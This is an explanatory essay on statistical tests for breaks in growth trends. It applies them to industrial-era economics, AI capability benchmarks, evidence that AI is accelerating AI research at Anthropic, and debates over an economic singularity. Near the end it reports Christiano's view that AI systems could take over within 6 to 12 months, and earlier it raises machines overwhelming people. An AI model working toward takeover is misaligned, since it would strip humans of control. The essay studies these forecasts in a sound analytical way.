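If S₁ is 177.6 and S₂ is 152, F is 25.6/4, or 6.4. If there were no break, F would exceed 4.1 only one time in twenty, so by the usual standard growth has changed.

This standard is fair only if the researcher had a reason to test that date before looking at the data. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best one has many chances to find a break that isn't there. In a long series with no break, the best date in the middle 70% of the series will pass the ordinary threshold about 40% of the time. Reducing false alarms to one in twenty requires a threshold of about 8.7, so the 6.4 in the example no longer passes.

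Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure divides the series into the segments that give the smallest sum of squared errors, then tests whether adding another break would reduce the errors by more than chance would. Such tests usually ignore dates close to either end, because a trend fitted to only two or three years can match almost any data. A test that leaves out 15% at each end cannot detect a break in the last six years of a 40-year series.

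### How many years of data does it take?

Suppose growth has long averaged 2% and then rises to 3%, while random yearly noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. One good year means little, because even without a change about three years in ten would have growth of 3% or more. Averaging over n years shrinks the noise to 2/√n. The usual standard requires a gap of about twice that, and the gap here is 1 point:

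1 = 2 × 2/√n, so n = 16

After 16 years, the chance of detecting the rise is still about 50%, because random variation can push the measured average below 3%. The table also shows the wait for an 80% chance of detection, and the longer waits when the date of the change is unknown and the gap has to be about three times the noise.

| Change in growth | Date of break | Even chance of detection | 80% chance |
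|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | known | 16 years | 31 years |
| 2% to 3% | unknown | 35 years | 57 years |
| 2% to 10% | known or unknown | 1 year | 1 year |

The time needed to recognise a change in growth falls with the square of the change's size, so a rise of 8 percentage points takes only a sixty-fourth as much data to detect as a rise of 1 point. In the first year at 10%, growth would typically be four standard deviations above the old average, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 years. In practice, economists would want a second year of data to rule out a rebound like that of 2021, when world output grew by about 6%, but only because it had shrunk by about 3% in 2020.

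Small changes in growth matter even while they are undetectable. After 16 years at 3% instead of 2%, the economy is 17% larger than it would have been. A gradual change is no easier to detect. If growth rose from 2% by 0.1 percentage points a year, the increase would take about 17 years to detect with the same test, by which time growth would have reached 3.7%.

These figures assume that each year's shock shifts the level of output permanently, as a deep recession often does. If every shock reversed itself the following year, as with a single bad harvest, someone tracking the level of output could spot the rise in growth from 2% to 3% in about three years. Real economies fall between these two cases.

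### What people noticed at the time

The economists who lived through the industrial revolution had no national accounts to test for a change of trend. Adam Smith described a pin factory in 1776 but expected a country's growth to stop once it had all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed. Four decades later, David Ricardo thought that farming ever poorer land would eventually stop growth. In 1848 John Stuart Mill still expected a stationary economy, and doubted whether machines had yet lightened anyone's daily work.

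Other people did notice the factories. The magistrate Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 of his astonishment at the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years. But seeing that an industry is growing quickly is different from concluding that the whole economy's growth rate has risen for good. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote of an "industrial revolution" in 1837, but the term became common in English only in the 1880s, through Arnold Toynbee's lectures. Annual productivity growth in England also rose by only about 0.3 percentage points after 1810.

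Economists recognised the slowdown after the 1960s sooner because they had the statistics. William Nordhaus published *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* in 1972, a year before the date most economists now give for its start. By 1979 Edward Denison had written a book on the slowdown but still called it a mystery.

Statistical proof took longer. In 1989 Perron treated the 1973 oil shock as a known break in American growth. Lawrence Christiano objected in 1992 that economists had picked the date after looking at the data. Once he allowed for this, he could not reject the hypothesis of a single trend in post-war American output, almost twenty years after the supposed break.

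Early warnings can also be wrong. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen warned that slower population growth and a shortage of new inventions threatened the United States with lasting stagnation. Within fifteen years, the world economy began the fastest growth in its history. Nordhaus's early warning proved right, but neither he nor Hansen had enough data to establish whether the trend had changed.

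### Breaks in measures of AI ability

AI researchers can test for breaks sooner than economists, because new models appear every few weeks and the changes are large. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in a separate measure, the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

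A more thorough analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. The curves included a straight line, two lines with a break, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Predicting new data is a much harder test of a curve than getting a high R² on the data it was fitted to.

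Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the index alone, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, and non-reasoning models by 6 points a year. Dividing the models by type avoids having to search for the best-fitting date, but it is still a choice made with hindsight.

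Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The data therefore show that progress sped up in 2024, but not whether it jumped once to a new steady rate or has kept accelerating. The three measures also deal mostly with programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models on the results. The fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

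The evaluation group METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the trend in time horizons depends on the tasks and the starting date.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
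|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At a doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, and at 89 days about 17-fold. The doubling times down a column suggest that progress has sped up a great deal. But revising the set of tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth without any change in the AI systems. METR considers the new set an improvement, and the new figure is within the old one's margin of error.

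The measure is also running out of difficult tasks. In May 2026, METR added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A further acceleration would therefore be hardest to measure in the strongest models, where it would be most likely to appear.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

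A second possible break is more recent. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

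An unchanged trend falls outside the interval, but the interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. Other reasonable methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. If anyone chose October 2025 because progress seemed to speed up then, the interval is also too narrow. METR did have evidence beyond the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

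Outsiders also see the trend later than the company does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. He thinks adding the internal models makes that reading untenable. Adding them also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

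Even a company watching for a change of trend may recognise it late. Anthropic has set itself a threshold to warn of research automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

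By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI had automated some parts of the research while people remained involved.

Public scores are consistent with the finding of no significant acceleration. Epoch AI's index put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 166 for Gemini 4 Argon eleven months later. That is about 13 points a year, close to the rate for leading models since 2024. Two scores, each with a margin of error of a few points, can't rule out a modest speed-up, but they give no sign that Google's rate of progress doubled.

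In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. His remark and the October finding could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady.

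A calculation by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, shows why even substantial help from AI may be hard to detect. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress depends on better software and more computing power for training. Better software in turn depends on researchers' work and computing power for experiments, which Cotra treats as about equally important. If computing power grows as before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Researchers' work then has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.

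By the same reasoning, if AI made researchers 50% more productive, software would improve about 22% faster (the square root of 1.5), and overall progress would speed up by only about 11–15%. A change that small could easily go unnoticed with only a few model scores a year. So Google could be getting a lot of help from AI even if its models' scores show no visible change in trend. A doubling like Anthropic's would require far more help.

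Faster progress in models need not mean faster progress in everything they are used for. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope around January 2026 in public records of discoveries. Discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, but there was no dramatic acceleration in optimisation. METR published this in August, before the large releases of AI-written mathematics that autumn, so the finding for mathematics is probably out of date.

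Experiments on ordinary work have become harder to run. In METR's early 2025 trial, software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) thinks AI now makes developers faster than it did then, but calls its newer data only very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The early 2025 slowdown came after the 2024 acceleration in test scores, so faster improvement in models doesn't immediately speed up people's work.

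### Output and productivity

AI companies' revenue seems to be accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

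Combined sales can grow faster each year without any company speeding up. If one company starts with sales of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Hanson's sums of exponential modes accelerate for the same reason. The combined growth rate rises until the faster company dominates, then levels off at tenfold a year.

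Statistics for whole economies show no clear change of trend. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found that output per person in the most advanced economies had grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. That period includes the spread of electricity, cars and computers. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at about 3.3% in both 2024 and 2025, below the average of 3.7% for 2000–2019.

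American productivity growth seems to have risen slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that output per hour grew by about 2% a year between the end of 2019 and 2025, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.1%, so this could be a return to normal. If yearly noise is about 1.3 percentage points, a rise of half a point would take about 27 years to confirm. Building data centres also adds to measured output, whether or not their computers make anyone more productive.

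Computers took a long time to affect growth figures. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't revive until the mid-1990s. The lack of a break in the trend so far is good evidence that AI has not pushed growth to anything like 10%, because a change that large would show within a year or two. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect. If AI had raised world growth by one percentage point in 2024, with yearly noise of 2 points, economists would have only an even chance of confirming it by 2040.

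## Do past accelerations make a future singularity more or less likely?

Writers who largely agree on the history have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Most of their arguments are about whether the growth rate of gross world product will make another lasting jump. Davidson calls growth of more than 30% a year "explosive". A rate of 30% is about ten times the present one and would double the world economy every 2.6 years.

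| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent (Hanson) | Growth has jumped to a much higher rate at least twice. The next jump will resemble the earlier ones. | Another jump is likely, perhaps within a century. |
| Continuation (Alexander, Christiano, Davidson) | Growth sped up for millennia because more people had more ideas, which supported more people. This loop broke when richer families had fewer children. AI researchers could close it again. | With advanced AI, growth would speed up again. |
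| Deflation (Chaisson) | Cosmic history contains many transitions to more complex systems. A technological singularity would be one more. | It may be near, but it is no more important than the others. |
| Saturation (Modis, Korotayev) | No rate of change can become infinite, so a hyperbola must end before its date. Population growth slowed down as its date approached. | The date marks a turn to slower change. |
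| Steadiness (many economists) | Income per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Electricity and computers did not change this. | AI probably won't change it either. |
| Ignorance (Garfinkel) | The early figures are poor, and the causes of growth kept changing. | History can't settle the matter, so it depends on what AI can do. |

### Growth has jumped before

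Hanson estimated the economy's next doubling time by assuming that the next jump would be about as large as the earlier ones. In the model he preferred, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 with farming and 140 with industry. He also counted an older transition, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. The largest brains had doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times as long as hunting economies took to double. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these three factors gives between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year.

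To estimate when the industrial mode of growth would end, Hanson assumed that it would last for about as many doublings as an earlier mode had. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming, and the age of growing brains had about 16 doublings. The estimated dates depend on the model and on what one counts.

| Model and count | Dates for the next jump | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
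| Three modes, doublings of total output | 1976, 1996, 2072 | 1.3–2.3 weeks |
| Three modes, doublings of the leading mode alone | 2067, 2075, 2120 | 1.3–2.3 weeks |
| Four added curves | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 | 18 days to 4 years |

A jump in growth would come with little warning. In Hanson's sketch of one, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its former value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, so 3% growth would become about 3.2%. No statistical test could distinguish that rise from ordinary yearly variation. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

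Three ratios are a tiny sample, and their close agreement depends on the model. The four added curves fit the past almost as well and allow a doubling time of four years, about a hundred times longer than in the preferred forecast. Three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. His equations also don't explain why growth jumped, so they give no reason to expect the next jump to be the same size.

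Hanson replies that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. Davidson makes a similar point with growth rates. World output grew by about 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% in 1900, and each figure was far above anything earlier. Someone who had ruled out growth beyond the observed range would have been wrong both times. This is a good argument that a large jump is possible, but it doesn't support a doubling time of two weeks over one of two years. Hanson thinks the difference hardly matters in the long run, because even twenty doublings of two years each would take only forty years.

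A fair count of precedents should also include the upturns that faded. Classical Greece, Song China and Golden Age Holland all grew unusually fast for a time, but none of them moved the world to a permanently higher growth rate. Such cases make it harder to tell whether a new upturn is a lasting jump, though they don't reduce the number of lasting jumps in the past.

### Two clocks, two answers

How likely is another break in the next hundred years if the past is the only guide? Suppose there have been two, farming and industry, in the last 10,000 years. That is one per 5,000 years, so the next century should contain 0.02 breaks on average. If breaks occur at random, the chance of at least one is

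1 − e^(−0.02) = 2%

The same two breaks give a very different answer if one counts doublings of output instead of years. The average of Hanson's 8.9 and 7.6 is 8.25 doublings per break. At 3% growth, output doubles every 23 years, so a century contains 4.35 doublings and should have 4.35/8.25 = 0.53 breaks on average:

1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%

The clock makes such a difference because it determines how much each period counts. Every century counts equally on the calendar, but on the output clock a century at today's growth rate counts as much as nearly a million years of hunting, when output took 224,000 years to double.

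There are good reasons to prefer output. AI Impacts found that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the economy's size. In his account of long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, Roodman attributes this to larger economies having more capacity to innovate. Hanson suggests that a larger economy may also make more attempts to find a new growth mode.

Counting the years people have lived supports the same conclusion. On the usual population estimates, people lived roughly 800 billion years in total between 10,000 BC and 1800. A population of nine to ten billion will live more than that in the next century. If each year of a person's life carries the same small chance of a decisive idea, the next century offers more chances than the whole farming age did.

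The output clock is also less sensitive to the starting date. Moving the start back from 10,000 years ago to two million years ago lowers the calendar estimate from 2% to 0.01%. The output estimate already includes the hunting age, which lasted almost all of those two million years but had only about nine doublings of output.

However, 41% is too high even on the output clock, because it leaves out the doublings since the last break. In Hanson's model, industry had doubled output more than 9.2 times by 2000, and output has doubled about once more since then. Including these doublings gives two breaks in 26.7 doublings, which lowers the chance of a break in the next century to 28%. The recent lack of acceleration is also much stronger evidence against a break on this clock. Output has doubled more than three times since 1960, which is about an eighth of all the doublings on record, while the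 same years are less than 1% of the last 10,000.

Both estimates are very imprecise because they rely on only two events. Using the usual 95% range for a rate based on two events, the 2% estimate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, and the 41% estimate anywhere from 6% to 85%. The estimate based on the output clock also depends on continued growth. If world growth fell to 1%, a century would contain only 1.4 doublings, and the estimate would fall from 41% to 16%.

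The calendar would be the better clock if breaks depended on something that takes a fixed time, such as genetic change. That may have been true of breaks among the earliest humans, but it is hard to believe of the one that came with steam engines. Some version of the output clock therefore seems more reasonable, but the argument for it relies on a theory of why growth sped up, and that theory may have stopped applying when population growth slowed.

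### Could AI restart the old trend?

The continuation argument depends on this theory. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can invest part of their output in new ones. Workers used to be accumulable too, since more food allowed more children to survive. This stopped in the leading economies around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

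With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less to output. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops until nobody is left to use them. AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because investors could buy more AI workers as well as more machines.

Suppose $100 worth of AI systems and machines produces $40 of goods a year, including more machines, and the owners reinvest half of it. If nothing wears out, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year, and so does output. If research doubles what the machines produce, to $80, growth doubles to 40%. Here, better technology raises the growth rate, and faster growth pays for more AI researchers, who improve the technology further. Alexander described this as turning money into researchers.

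Kremer found some historical support for the underlying theory in five regions that had little contact with one another before 1500. According to Davidson, the larger a region's population was in 10,000 BC, the more advanced its technology was in 1500, with no exceptions. The probability of such a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120. But Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain both its larger population and its more advanced technology.

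An obvious objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per head growing at its usual rate of about 2% a year. If the same relationship held, research effort would have to double every 2.6 years for growth of 10%, and about every ten months for growth of 30%. The number of human researchers could never grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers might if the supply of computing power grew quickly enough. Davidson therefore thinks AI could overcome this obstacle, and most of the growth models he examined imply the same, provided that AI can replace people in nearly every kind of work.

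That proviso is the weakest part of the argument. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed that a few essential tasks that nobody can automate could hold back the whole economy. Suppose a tenth of all work still needs people, who cannot do it any faster. If everyone moves into those jobs, output can rise tenfold at most, however good the machines become. But a tenfold rise over ten years is still growth of 26% a year, so bottlenecks of this kind may make explosive growth brief without preventing it.

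Other obstacles include regulation, scarce materials and experiments that take a fixed time. Davidson replies that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and that individual firms manage 30%. But China was copying methods that already existed elsewhere, and a fast-growing firm can hire workers and buy supplies from the rest of the economy, while the world as a whole has no outside economy to copy or buy from. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

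It is also uncertain whether smaller families ended the acceleration. If it ended because ideas became harder to find, adding researchers might not restore it. Davidson's models suggest that growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century if population had continued to respond to output, even as ideas became harder to find. But he admits that it is reasonable to be unsure. The slowdown of the 1970s also came too soon for falling births to explain it.

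In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of over a third that it would cause explosive growth. Someone who now thinks such AI is 90% likely this century, and keeps one in three for the second probability, would get 30%. Even if the AI were certain to arrive, the question would remain mostly open, because the second probability depends on growth theory and possible bottlenecks.

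### One singularity among many

Chaisson uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, so he finds scores of them in the past, including the first stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and human language. He also thinks that a technological singularity is near, and that the energy flowing through each gram of society and its machines is rising faster than exponentially. But he sees no reason to regard the next transition as more fundamental than the others.

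This argument reduces the importance of a singularity, but not its likelihood. Importance in the history of the universe is also different from importance to people. The arrival of machines that outdo people might be an ordinary event on a cosmic scale and still decide whether people survive.

Chaisson argues that earlier transitions usually led to coexistence. Galaxies still exist alongside the stars that formed in them, and plants alongside animals. But stars don't compete with galaxies, and elsewhere in the same chapter he describes evolution as having "few winners and mostly losers". He also says he can't tell from his data whether machines will merge with people, overwhelm them or live beside them. The hope of coexistence therefore depends on which examples he chose, and extinct species would have supported a more pessimistic conclusion.

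### Does the date mark a slowdown?

Modis read the same data as evidence that change is about to slow. In a comment printed with Chaisson's chapter, he pointed to a levelling-off in the curve for machines and argued that the rapid rise was the early part of an S-curve. Chaisson's figures for five generations of American fighter jets give this only weak support. The jets' energy rate densities, in millions of ergs per second per gram, are 26, 47, 57, 61 and 82. The increase from one generation to the next falls from 81% to 21% and then 7%, but rises to 34% for the last generation.

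Chaisson agrees that particular systems often follow S-curves. He describes the overall rise as the sum of many such curves, with new systems taking over as old ones level off. For example, piston engines can reach their limit while jet engines are still improving. If he is right, an S-curve in one technology is weak evidence about technology as a whole.

Korotayev makes the saturation argument more carefully. He compares his own dates of 2027 and 2029 with von Foerster's 2026. Population stopped following von Foerster's curve several decades before 2026, and Korotayev thinks the acceleration of technology and the economy ended in much the same way. He cites many studies that found slower growth in recent decades.

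Korotayev is right that hyperbolic growth must end before the date when the formula reaches infinity, but the formula doesn't determine what happens next. Growth could slow, settle at a high constant rate, or keep accelerating more gently for a while. Population growth slowed because people chose smaller families, and biology would soon have capped its rate anyway. No similar cap is known for machines. Davidson notes that some bacteria can double in ten minutes and plankton populations in a day, so fast growth of complex systems is physically possible, at least while food lasts.

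Korotayev and Davidson both think that a feedback between people and technology drove a long acceleration, and that the change in population growth ended it. They disagree about whether anything can take the place of population growth. The slowdown since the 1970s is good evidence for Korotayev's view as long as research depends on human beings, but much weaker evidence if AI can do it. Modis's forecasts don't help decide between them, because his predicted peak of change has moved with the date of each fit.

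### A century and a half at 2%

The simplest argument against a singularity is that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% a year. This growth has made Americans about 19 times as rich in 150 years, and the Depression of the 1930s was the only large interruption. Electric light, cars, antibiotics and the Internet each transformed daily life, but none permanently raised the growth rate.

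Economists mostly expect this to continue. Davidson describes a survey in which the experts' average forecast for growth per head up to 2100 was 2.1% a year. All of them thought there was at least a 90% chance that it would stay below 5%. However, they rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. The survey included figures for the twentieth century but not for the longer acceleration before it, and it had no questions about advanced AI.

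Steady past growth would be stronger evidence if economists knew why it had been steady. In most growth theories, a constant growth rate requires a number in the model to have one exact value. For example, if knowledge grows in proportion to a power of existing knowledge, the power must be exactly 1. Knowledge becomes infinite in finite time if the power is any higher, and growth keeps slowing if it is any lower. One recent theory, by the economist Pietro Peretto, avoids this problem because new firms appear at just the rate needed to keep growth constant. But it implies that banning new firms would make output infinite in finite time, which seems implausible.

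Davidson's preferred explanation for the steady 2% income growth is that the number of researchers grew fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. He gives about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately produced this trend. If it did, income growth should slow too, since the UN expects population growth to fall. On this view, the trend is unlikely to last even without advanced AI, in which case Davidson mostly expects slower growth.

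Defenders of the steady trend can reply that people have always had a reason to think the next technology would be different. Davidson accepts that, in one sense, he is claiming that AI is different. Electricity and computers took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. AI that could take over nearly all tasks, including research, would be a different kind of change, and the record since 1870 contains no example of it. The record is better evidence about AI that remains a tool, because earlier powerful tools also left growth near 2%.

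### If history can't settle it

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concludes that we have less reason to expect a future explosion of growth than many people had supposed. The early data are too poor to establish that growth was hyperbolic, and the industrial revolution may have been a single transition rather than part of a long trend of accelerating growth that AI could restore.

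Davidson has similar doubts but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that if nobody understands why growth has risen so much in the past, we can't rule out another rise. He calls this the "ignorance story" and sees it as a reason to keep treating explosive growth as a real possibility. The two views are compatible, because Garfinkel's conclusion is mainly about how much history supports that possibility, and weak evidence for an explosion isn't evidence that one won't happen.

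In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano said that even an answer of "maybe" is a large change for someone who had assumed that the future would resemble the last few decades. In practice, the historical record led him to look closely at the technology. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky makes long-run growth part of his case that this century may be the most important in history, but he also describes the fit to an accelerating pattern as reasonable yet ambiguous.

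Roodman thinks that even an unreliable model deserves some weight, because forecasts based on the details of a case often go wrong. Someone who gives his hyperbolic model a 10% chance of being right should put the chance of explosive growth this century at nearly 10%, since such growth is almost certain under the model. But the 10% is a guess, and world output since 1990 has been lower than in most of Roodman's simulations, which is a reason to choose a smaller number.

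He also pointed out that a singularity is still possible without smooth acceleration. If growth comes in jumps like those Hanson describes, the jump after the next one could follow within days and have a doubling time of seconds. This is probably better seen as a sign that the pattern must fail somewhere than as a forecast.

### What forecasters expect now

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually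 all tasks before 2028.

They rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR also judged that a change in the growth of training compute could not explain the speed-up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), but the material Anthropic redacted includes METR's evidence for this.

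The group's earlier forecasts also came from data on AI, and they have moved a good deal in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

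Part of the April change came from Kokotajlo's revised judgement of how much ability the job requires. He had thought that an automated programmer would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but lowered this to one-year tasks after seeing a new model. He estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. At that pace, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

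By August the group preferred a different method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the method estimates how long that gain takes to double. Forecasters then don't have to decide what length of task is enough, but they still have to measure the speed-up accurately and assume that the gain keeps doubling.

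Others have shortened their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics.

The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments in 2023, were more cautious about the wider economy. They found explosive growth plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. They left open questions about regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation, among other things. These matter more for automating the whole economy than for automating research done on a computer, so one could accept the forecast for 2027 and still share their doubts.

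The forecast for 2027 is of a superhuman AI researcher, not of 30% growth. Factories, hospitals and building sites could stay much as they are for years after one exists. The date is also earlier than 2032, the first of the dates still to come in Hanson's projections.

### How much depends on history?

One way to separate the two kinds of evidence is to start with a probability based on history alone, then update it on recent progress in AI. Suppose this progress is ten times as likely in a world that will have a break this century as in one that won't. The odds of a break then rise tenfold, so a 2% chance (odds of 1 to 49) becomes 17% (10 to 49). The table shows the result for both clocks.

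| How strongly progress in AI favours a break | Starting from the calendar clock | Starting from the output clock |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2% | 41% |
| 10 times as likely | 17% | 87% |
| 100 times as likely | 67% | 99% |

If the evidence from AI is only moderately strong, a break is unlikely on one historical clock and probable on the other. If it is very strong, a break is more likely than not on both. Nobody has measured how strong it is. Faster research at one company is evidence that a break is coming, but world output has not clearly changed, which is evidence against a large break having already begun.

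The arguments also differ in how much they rely on history. Hanson's projection uses only the record of past growth, and he discusses computers mainly as a possible cause of the next acceleration. Davidson's argument depends on history as evidence that the feedback loop once worked and on AI as evidence that it can work again. The AI Futures Project's forecast would not change if every population estimate before 1900 were wrong, but a year without progress in AI would remove most of the evidence for it.
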